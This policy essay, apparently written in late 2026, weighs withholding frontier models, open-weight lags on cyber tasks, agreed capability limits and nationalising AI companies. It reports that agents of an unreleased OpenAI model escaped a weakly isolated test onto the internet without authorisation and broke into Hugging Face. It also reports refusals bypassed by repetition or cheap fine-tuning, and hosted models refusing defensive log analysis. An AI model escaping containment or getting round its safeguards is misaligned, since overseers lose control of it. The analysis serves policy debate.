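The case for excluding rivals rests on a real danger. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that American officials suspected entities in China could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure. A Chinese state-linked group had already used Claude Code for espionage in 2025. According to AsiaOne, US restrictions on selling the best AI chips to China have also helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. If Chinese developers could freely use American models, they could distil them and offset some of the effect of the chip controls.

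But those spies used ordinary commercial accounts, and a nationality rule mainly stops people who give their real identity. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the United States offer China highly controlled access to Mythos in return for restraint. That would require more trust than the two governments have shown, though this autumn they made progress on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

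None of these security arguments requires cutting off allies. Officials have reason to check foreign customers carefully, since a Chinese buyer could hide behind a company in Canada or Germany, but that risk doesn't justify excluding all foreign customers.

Critics say such treatment drives customers to China. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries worried about losing access will probably turn to Chinese products. CEPA claims that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. In India, American control over access has strengthened the debate about AI sovereignty, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Chinese state media outlet Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) promotes the country's open models as affordable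 tools for less developed nations.

There is no evidence that customers have switched because of the directive. Chinese models have been becoming more popular abroad since early 2025 because they are cheap and improving, so further growth after June would be weak evidence that the directive had an effect. In early December, TMTPost's *【数智周报】DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码* reported that one DeepSeek model had reached a record 100 trillion tokens, which indicates heavy use but not where the users are or what they used before. In a survey of founders backed by the American start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the companies ran most of their work on open-weight models, mostly through American hosts or on their own hardware. Fear of an export ban is unlikely to explain an American start-up's choice. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model in July, but it did so because American models had refused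 its requests.

A better test would compare foreign and American customers of the same developer. Both groups lost Fable 5 in June, but foreign customers have more reason to fear a repeat. If they have since moved a larger share of their spending to Chinese models than similar American customers have, the directive is a likely cause. Anthropic and the large cloud companies probably have much of the data for this comparison, but none has published one.

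## Can a powerful model be withheld, and who bears the cost?

Foreign customers and hackers who lose access to an American model may find a Chinese one good enough, so withholding a model at best delays their access to similar capabilities. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts, who uses it well, who goes without the model, and how widely the model is withheld.

### The public, outsiders and the developer

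A developer can keep a model from the public while sharing it with chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It can keep the model from everyone outside the company, which is what people usually mean by withholding. Or it can go without the model too, by not training it or not running it once trained.

| Case | The public | Chosen outsiders | The developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
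| Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 during the export controls | No | No | Americans only |
| The government's 30-day review | No | Officials only | Perhaps with limits |
| OpenAI's top models during a pause in September 2026 | No | No | No training or evaluation |

Most restrictions and proposals limit access only for the public or outsiders. The exception in the table is OpenAI's own decision to pause. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company's leaders disclosed the pause in November and said it had come "at a real competitive cost".

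A model that no outsider can use may still do harm, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. Commey recounts that OpenAI was running IM1, the unreleased model mainly responsible, with reduced safeguards, and that its agents worked together without authorisation and got onto the internet. No restriction on releases would have prevented this. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's staff for weakening the safeguards and failing to isolate the test properly, and complain that regulators give too little attention to how developers run such models. Withholding a model only from outsiders also leaves the developer with the commercial advantage of using it first.

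Officials may have withheld more models than the public knows about. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on December 6, reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". It did not name the models or explain what a rejection involved. If the report is right, the White House's assurance in July that companies alone decide what to release is no longer accurate.

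### What the time is for

Withholding a model is attractive mainly because the developer can reverse it, unlike publishing the weights. If officials are unsure how dangerous a model is, waiting keeps open the choice between releasing and withholding it.

While a model is withheld, software makers can repair their products, as the Glasswing firms did with many of the flaws they found. Testers can also attack the model's safeguards so the developer can strengthen them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the interval before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders. Once they do, anyone can use a model with similar skills without the developer's monitoring. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, testers overcame the refusals by repeating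 the request a few times.

A delay protects people only if defenders finish and install their repairs. Commey therefore wants developers to tie defenders' early access to milestones, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not install them alone. If a government announces a 60-day delay without asking what defenders will finish in that time, it cannot tell whether the delay worked.

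### A model of who waits

Commey's model of access can also be used to weigh this benefit against the harm that delay causes. It covers sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies; opportunistic attackers, who mostly depend on what is publicly available; and ordinary defenders, such as small companies and volunteer software maintainers. In the model, as explained earlier, restriction favours the sophisticated adversaries exactly when they find substitutes at a higher rate (λ_S) than the defenders do (λ_D). Meeting this condition does not by itself make release the better choice, because release also adds to what every group can do.

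The chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). At illustrative annual rates (λ) of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the chances after one year are about 39 and 50 per cent. A release at the start would therefore make a difference to defenders somewhat more often than to sophisticated adversaries. But it would also make a difference to nearly all opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise still lack a substitute. Much of the argument about withholding depends on whether these attackers would do more damage with the model than the extra defenders would prevent.

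To compare policies, the model adds up the effects of each over time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit of wider access, which includes privacy, competition, local control and the freedom to inspect a model. H is the yearly harm, which grows as adversaries' capabilities pull ahead of defenders' and as opportunistic misuse increases. I is a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. The discount rate ρ is 0.35, so a benefit or harm a year from now counts for about 70 per cent as much as the same one today.

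| Policy | Yearly benefit b | One-time loss I | Total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer's servers | 0.08 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Chosen defenders first, then open weights after 1.72 years | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.38, discounted | −1.067 |
| Open weights with safeguards, at once | 0.34 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Open weights with few restrictions, at once | 0.40 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the order and the size of the gaps matter. On these figures, giving defenders a long head start does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both do clearly better than permanent control.

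### When a head start is nearly worthless

One of Commey's cases shows how a long delay can achieve very little. Suppose chosen defenders get Heron one year before everyone else. They need two years on average to put protection in place, a rate of μ = 0.5 a year. Sophisticated adversaries need only three months on average to find a substitute, so λ_S = 4. The head start works if defenders finish before the adversaries have a substitute and before the year is over. For a head start of τ years, the probability is:

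μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)) = 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.11

Extending the head start forever would barely help, because the probability could never exceed one in nine. The defenders need to work faster.

The result is much better with the table's assumed rates, under which defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5) and adversaries about a year. A one-year head start works about 70 per cent of the time. A 93-day head start, the time between Glasswing's launch and the general sale of GPT-5.6, works about 42 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured either rate, so these figures are not estimates for Glasswing itself.

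### The assumption that matters most

Commey calls the ranking of benefits the most consequential structural assumption, and the figures in the table support this. A constant benefit of b a year is worth b/0.35 in total, so open weights with safeguards gain about 0.97 from these benefits and controlled access gains 0.23. The difference of 0.74 is about twice the lead of safeguarded open weights over controlled access. If wider access brought no extra benefits of this kind, controlled access would rank first among the four policies.

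The benefit figures in the table, like the rates, are illustrations. The same equation can support release or control, depending on how much the reader thinks open models help competition and privacy.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access ranked first in 18 per cent of all combinations, 38 per cent of those with the most severe opportunistic misuse and 2.5 per cent of those with the mildest. Widening the range of assumptions raised the overall share to 32 per cent. These percentages depend on the assumptions chosen and are not the odds that a policy is right.

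The model also assumes that a developer already has a dangerous AI system and, even under the strictest policy it considers, can run that system and serve some customers. It therefore gives no estimate of what society would lose if a developer withheld a system from everyone or never built it.

### Who pays for the delay

A developer that limits a model to approved customers can still earn subscription revenue, collect usage data and keep control of the market. Much of the harm falls on others, including a small company that stays exposed because it could not use the model to find its own security flaws. Commey concludes that such a developer may want more restriction than is good for society. A developer that gains customers by publishing a model's weights may want too little restriction, because it does not bear the harm from crimes that strangers commit with the model.

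Full withholding hurts developers more because they also lose sales. The harm is greatest if they are not allowed to use the model themselves, since competitors can then overtake them. This helps explain why companies rarely propose such restraint unless others will accept it too.

Restricting access to a model is especially bad for defenders when a hostile state already has an equivalent one. The restriction then takes nothing from that state, so it is worthwhile only if the opportunistic misuse it prevents and the irreversible loss it avoids together outweigh what defenders give up.

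Safeguards on hosted models can hinder defenders. In July, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose open weights let it run the model on its own machines and keep the evidence away from outside providers. Hugging Face recommended that developers keep the safeguards on hosted models, and that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own machines for work that hosted models refuse.

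### How long does a delay last?

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives some idea of how long withholding a model can delay wider access to similar capabilities. AISI measures the lag by finding the earlier closed model that performs most like a given open one. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The best open-weight models, which were Chinese, therefore trailed by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

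The substitutes are also cheap. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

The same month, on July 16, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the first official tests. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, into working attacks. They also used The Last Ones, a simulated break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average score on ExploitBench.

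| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | – |
| Average step reached in the 32-step break-in | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated break-in once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. That one success means a person who can't afford a closed model can now run this kind of attack against a small, badly defended network. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the attacker started with some access to it.

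These results fit a lag of several months. According to Mosk, two closed models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, averaged 16 and 22 steps in the same exercise. Kimi K3 therefore did slightly better than Opus 4.6, which is five months older, and much worse than Mythos Preview, which is three months older. Kimi K3 was much weaker at building complete attacks from known flaws, so a government that wanted to delay that skill might gain more time than the average lag suggests.

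The comparison probably exaggerates the difference an ordinary criminal would notice. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but customers get the models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in ability. Withholding a model may also lengthen the lag, because rivals cannot query it and train on its answers. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be small if rivals improve mostly through their own research.

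A government that restricts access to a model for much longer than about six months needs a reason other than keeping the skill scarce. By then, state adversaries and the defenders who can afford to run a substitute will probably have one.

### Would restricting open weights help?

A government that wants a longer delay could try to stop developers from publishing weights. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this could make people less safe. Gomes expects people in countries that cannot train their own models to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators if they can no longer download models and have no approved alternative. Officials would then see less of how people use AI, and the dangerous uses would continue.

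There is some evidence that restrictions displace activity. American prosecutors dismantled a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. But chips are harder to copy than weights, and the survey mostly concerns office workers. Neither example shows that a limit on open weights would increase serious attacks. Such a limit might well reduce serious attacks by opportunists, who tend to use whatever is easy to get.

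Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable to tampering. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by retraining it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. This weakens the claim that closed models are safe, but not the case for keeping them closed. The developer of a closed model can inspect retraining requests or shut the service down, but neither would stop someone who has their own copy of the weights.

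As an alternative, Gomes proposes safeguards in the hardware. Chips could keep a verifiable record of large training runs and limit jobs that lack approval, under an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. This would let weights circulate while making the riskiest uses visible. However, the safeguards would take years to have much effect, because chips already in use would keep working without them and small modified models can run on ordinary computers.

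### Withholding a discovery

The June disputes were about access to models, but by December officials were also worried about what companies had found using unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects online banking and private messages. VandeHei reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

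The New York Times reported on December 3 that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause cryptography research. The agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. One fear was that China could steal the results. On December 8, the agency responded to the reports by denying that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

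The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5 did not mention a pause. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

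A pause would have stopped the developers' own research. The companies describe a milder restriction, in which their staff may continue and only outsiders are denied access. The difference matters because the companies say early research gives defenders time to act. If they stopped, they might not learn that a worse attack was possible until somebody used it.

A mathematical idea is harder to keep secret than a model. A thief has to copy an enormous file to steal a model's weights, but might need only a few pages to learn an attack. Other researchers can also find the idea independently, as two companies did within months of each other, so there is reason to think the secret will not last long.

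Yet publishing the method immediately would be reckless, because nobody can repair the internet's encryption with a single update. Banks, governments and software companies each have to replace their old systems with post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer, and they have to pay for the work without seeing the evidence that makes it urgent.

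The National Security Agency has a conflict of interest because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. A secret weakness is useful to it while foreign targets remain exposed. But on December 2 it publicly urged everyone to move to the new standards immediately, so it was probably not trying to preserve such an advantage.

### Agreed limits on capability

In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer that reached one would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before making more capable models, even for its own use.

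An agreement of this kind needs a common measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests measuring how well a model predicts text after the first and largest phase of training. Perplexity measures how unsure the model is about the next word fragment. A perplexity of two means that it is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely answers. OpenAI tests this on internal computer code that it keeps out of the training data, and reports the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss.

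The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. By the time it reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models had begun to solve open mathematical problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small error in setting the limit could therefore allow or forbid a very large change in what models can do. Pachocki's first limit would hold until developers reached a specific milestone in monitoring their models' behavior.

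Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on December 4 with two objections, which The Rupture Brief summarises. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI may not mean the same thing at Anthropic. Developers could also obey a cap on the first phase of training and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous.

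OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 illustrate the second objection. Both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit based only on perplexity would have treated them the same. Perplexity could still serve as one measure among several if outsiders could check it. Neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation that would let the government block risky training.

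Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies would really have to wait for a safeguard that does not yet exist. But the objection is partly right, because companies that want to pass a limit can keep raising it if they also decide whether their own safeguards are good enough.

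If American developers stopped at an agreed limit and Chinese developers did not, Chinese models might reach the same level within months, judging by how far they have recently lagged on cyber tasks. Chinese developers might then take the lead, or they might slow down, since part of their progress may depend on copying American models. American companies could probably risk waiting a few months for better monitoring. For a longer pause, they would need either Chinese participation or good reason to believe that Chinese developers could not keep advancing without American models to copy.

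## What are the arguments for and against nationalising AI companies?

Agreed limits on capability would leave private companies to judge whether their own safeguards were good enough. People who favour nationalisation want the state to make that judgement, and usually also to decide who may use the models. In early 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had thought about a government takeover but it did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

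A state can gain considerable control without seizing anything. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a wide range of measures. It examines who keeps the weights, who can authorise a release, and who has the final say when the company and the state disagree.

### Six forms of public control

The table runs roughly from the least state control over a country's frontier models to the most, using the imagined model Heron.

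| Form | What the state would have | Who would decide who may use Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Public alternative | Its own model, alongside private ones | The company; a public agency would decide only for the public model |
| Minority shares | A claim on profits and perhaps a board seat | The company's managers, unless the shares carry a veto |
| Soft nationalisation | Growing powers over a company it does not own | The company and officials together |
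| Joint project with allies | A share in a model that several countries build | The member governments, under their voting rule |
| Full takeover of one company | Ownership of the company and its weights | Whoever the law puts in charge, such as a minister or a public board |
| Single national project | Direction of the country's only frontier programme | The officials who run the project |

Soft nationalisation usually proceeds in stages. The state begins by demanding information, as President Biden did in 2023 when he used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results. It then attaches conditions to releases, such as Lutnick's list of approved Mythos 5 users. Later, it ties the company's work to the government's through classified development and priority access to chips and power. The Cairo Review predicts that American developers will end up like defence contractors,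 privately owned but dependent on the state.

The government could build its own AI models instead of nationalising private companies. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed such a public alternative in 2023. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier argued that the government could train models without owning chip factories or data centres. He rejected licensing private models, although it would be easier, because the public would not control how companies trained them. A bank that could not get Heron could use the public model, but this would help only if that model were nearly as good.

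In an allied project, access would depend on the voting rule. Suppose the United States provided 60 per cent of the money and votes were proportional to contributions. With a simple majority, it could decide on access to Heron alone and deny the model to allies who had helped pay for it. If decisions needed two thirds of the votes, it would need the support of at least one partner. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing on Marginal Revolution (2026), sees a similar problem within Europe. If France's Mistral AI became the European champion, Germany would depend on France, which would itself depend on one private company.

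A single national project would combine the country's leading developers under government direction, though companies might survive as contractors. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted something like this. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that in November 2024 a congressional commission proposed an effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. A full takeover of one company could be less sweeping, because its competitors could keep operating. If a state took over only Heron's developer, it would own Heron outright, but a customer it refused could still buy a rival model.

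### Why shares do not settle access

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic did not take part. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, imposing a one-time 50 per cent tax on each company's stock, payable in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026).

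CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes Trump as saying of Sanders that on economics "we have certain things that aren't that far apart". But Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Neither plan appears to have produced a law or a signed deal with a frontier developer by early December.

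Shares give their owner a claim on a company's profits. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a half stake would be worth about $1,500 for each of some 340 million Americans. The fund could distribute cash only after the company paid dividends or the fund sold shares. Neither the value of the stake nor the payouts would determine whether Heron's developer sold the model to a twelve-person software firm.

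A government's influence over access would depend on the rights attached to its shares. With exactly half the votes, it could normally block a resolution but would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Under the Sanders bill, the government would use its votes and board seats to stop decisions it considered harmful and promote ones it considered beneficial, so it could try to set access policy through the board. A non-voting stake of the same size would bring in as much money but give the government no say.

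A very small stake can also give the government great power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute writes that the Trump administration used a special stake in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar veto over Heron's release would work much like a licence. The government can restrict access without owning shares, as it did a week after Trump's remark, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models off the market with a letter.

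Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who is not the senator, also oppose the equity plan. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they suspect that AI billionaires are open to it because the billionaires expect to get back more in favourable policy than they give up in stock. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax the companies' energy use and build public AI.

### A weapon in private hands

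The most forceful argument for nationalisation rests on the industry's own warnings. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Ackerman, a national security journalist, concludes that a few wealthy owners should not control such a technology.

Some readers took this for a bailout proposal, and one pointed out that France had paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman replied in a preface to a repost of the essay, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get no compensation. He called control of AI a question of sovereignty and said the government could use the Defense Production Act to take it, though it is doubtful that the Act grants that power.

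Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* made the argument more fully a year earlier. AI executives and their allies describe the technology as vital to national security, and Ackerman expected them to use that claim to seek public money if investors lost confidence. He argues that if the claim is true, AI is too important to leave to them, and if it is false, they lose their best case for a rescue.

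The developers' conduct also supports the case for nationalisation. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it was too dangerous, and in doing so accepted that some models are not ordinary products. The Cairo Review calls that idea the central premise behind state control.

These are good reasons for public authority over dangerous models, but they do not show that the state must own them. Private companies build missiles for the US military under public rules. Ackerman also overstates his case when he writes that Anthropic thinks a model should be "permitted" to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. The figure comes from a draft bill that would let regulators block a release expected to exceed that toll. The bill would not authorise smaller harms, though people can reasonably object that the threshold is too high.

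State control also differs from control by voters. In June, federal officials chose who could use Mythos 5, and voters never saw the criteria. Nationalisation would strengthen democratic control only if a law also required officials to explain their choices and let Congress or the courts overrule them.

### Who can guard the weights?

Another argument for nationalisation is that private companies cannot keep their models from foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all the American frontier developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has people or spyware inside them. This claim goes further than the public record, which contained no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

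The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes a forecasting exercise that found a serious gap in AI companies' security and counterespionage. The participants nonetheless considered direct, Cold War-style government management infeasible and wanted the government to act as a security partner instead.

The state's record on security is mixed. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite military security. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and one of the tools helped the WannaCry attack spread through British hospitals. A single national project would also put the most valuable weights and ideas behind one set of defences, so a successful spy might get them all. The evidence supports government help with security better than government ownership, because officials can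 vet a private company's staff and share intelligence with it.

### Sharing the gains

Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of them. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agrees and adds that if taxpayers rescue the industry when its bubble bursts, they should get ownership in return.

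Developers trained their models on an enormous amount of other people's writing, but those writers live all over the world. If their writing entitles them to a share of the gains, a Kenyan novelist has as strong a claim as an American one, yet a US fund would pay only Americans. Thierer would use broad-based taxes to address public concerns about AI. Taxes can share the gains without giving officials votes on a company's board. They also avoid the objection, which Ilya Somin raised in Reason (2026), that seizing half of a company's stock without compensation would violate the Constitution.

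Jacobin's point about a rescue is stronger, because the public would then be taking a risk that private investors had refused. In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the companies might collapse despite having useful products, because frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face nearly free competitors. In that case, they wrote, the government could take over the companies and split each in two. Research would go to national laboratories under congressional oversight. Computing would become a utility, perhaps locally or regionally owned, with strict limits on what it could charge. Staff would earn civil-service pay and could leave if they objected.

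The condition had not been met by early December, when both companies were still releasing new models. Lockwood doubts the comparison with utilities in any case, because a power company serves customers near its plants, whereas the AI supply chain faces global competition. An American who disliked the public service could buy a foreign model instead.

This plan and Ackerman's imply opposite approaches to access. Schneier and Nathan Sanders see models as commodities that should become open and useful to everyone, and they dismiss pursuing artificial general intelligence as fanciful. A utility that serves every customer on regulated terms would come close to equal access. Ackerman considers AI a weapon of mass destruction, which suggests that very few people should have it. A nationalised developer would still have to decide whether to supply Heron widely, like electricity, or restrict it,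 like a weapon.

### Would a single project slow the race?

Competing developers have little reason to wait for better safeguards if a rival will overtake them. Combining all the American developers into one project would allow it to pause without losing customers to another American company.

A combined American project might be able to pause for only one to four months longer than a single company can now before a rival caught up. This estimate assumes that two recent gaps are typical: OpenAI took about three months to put a rival to Mythos Preview on general sale, and the best Chinese open-weight models have trailed by about four to seven months on cyber tasks.

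The project could also go faster, because it would have all the developers' chips and researchers. The congressional proposal was meant to get the United States to superintelligence ahead of its rivals. Whether the project slowed the race would depend on what the president wanted from it.

Nationalisation could also provoke China. In 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that a Manhattan Project for AI could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive weapon would have reason to speed up its own programme or sabotage its rival's. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the embedding of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that American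 developers serve the state. An openly military project would confirm that view. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international body that might include China. Such a body could reduce this suspicion without changing who owns the companies.

### What competition contributes

Tyler Cowen objects to nationalising AI companies mainly on practical grounds. He argues that it would hand the lead to competitors, because governments have generally failed at advanced software on a large scale. The Manhattan Project succeeded through central control, he says, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises his argument, which he made in a column for The Free Press in March.

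The claim about who built the models is correct, and China provides some evidence for the rest of the argument. Its government could take over a developer much more easily than the US government could, yet it mostly steers companies through procurement, standards and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review attributes this partly to a fear that a nationalised laboratory would lose its best researchers and fall behind.

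No government has yet run an AI developer with a frontier budget. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories, but none has a model among the top fifty. A bigger budget might not be enough for a public developer to catch up. Marginal Revolution quotes Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm, who point out that Meta planned to spend $125 billion on chips this year, more than Germany's $114 billion defence budget, and was still failing to catch up with the leaders. Meta's difficulties also show that private ownership does not guarantee success.

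Thierer stresses that officials cannot know in advance which ideas will succeed. Companies try different ideas, customers reject most of them, and some succeed unexpectedly. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to protect its existing companies. Kahn led the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, in the late 1970s and decided that only abolishing the board would help passengers.

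The airlines were private, so this history is at least as relevant to soft nationalisation as to state ownership. On state ownership itself, Norberg describes in *Vodka, Burgers, and a Black Hole* (2026) how Swedish state companies ran up losses until the country turned to privatisation. Munger, Candela and Nick Cowen argue in *Research Briefs* (2026) that state control shields an industry from the market pressure that raises quality and lowers prices. All these writers publish with organisations that campaign for free markets, and their examples come from other industries.

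Supporters of public ownership such as Schneier and Sanders point to American public research in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. Much of that work had a clear technical goal, and the government was often the main customer. A general-purpose model has millions of users who want different things from it, so the warnings about commercial industries seem more relevant. Those warnings would matter less for a model built only to defend military networks.

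Schneier conceded in 2023 that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, but thought wider access would outweigh these drawbacks. Much of Thierer's criticism does not apply to a public model offered alongside private ones, since it would add a competitor, but applies most strongly to a single national project that would replace all competitors.

### The state as owner, regulator and customer

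Huddleston and DeHaven of the Cato Institute worry most about conflicting roles. Suppose the government owned half of Heron's developer and government testers found a weakness in the model's safeguards. A six-week delay would reduce the value of the government's shares, so officials would have a financial reason to overlook the problem. They would not have that reason to be lenient with a rival developer in which the government had no stake. Huddleston and DeHaven add that a procurement office might favour the company the government partly owned, and that officials might use their position to see user data they could not otherwise obtain.

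The government already has a conflict of interest without owning shares, because the National Security Agency helps judge how dangerous models are and is also likely to use them. Ownership would add a financial interest. The government could reduce that interest by putting non-voting shares in an independent fund, but would then give up the control that Bernie Sanders wants.

The US Steel case is evidence that officials will use a stake for political ends, since keeping an unprofitable plant open benefits local voters more than the company. There is less evidence about how widespread such interference is. Writers also disagree on how many stakes there are, with Thierer counting a dozen companies and Huddleston and DeHaven counting more than 20. Before AI companies became candidates for government stakes, Cowen (2025), in *Donald Trump's Worst Idea*, accused Trump of turning major businesses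 into arms of the government.

Supporters of nationalisation can reply that politics already affects who gets a model. That is a fair answer to anyone who opposes government ownership stakes but accepts secret lists and informal requests. Cato's Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) oppose both. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, they want Congress to reject ownership stakes and stop agencies from using export controls, procurement or informal pressure to favour particular companies.

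### One government with the only strong model

The most serious objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. In *The AI arms race* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI will become "the bad guy itself". He thinks the United States might behave worse with fewer constraints, and cites the Vietnam War as a reminder that it is not always a force for good.

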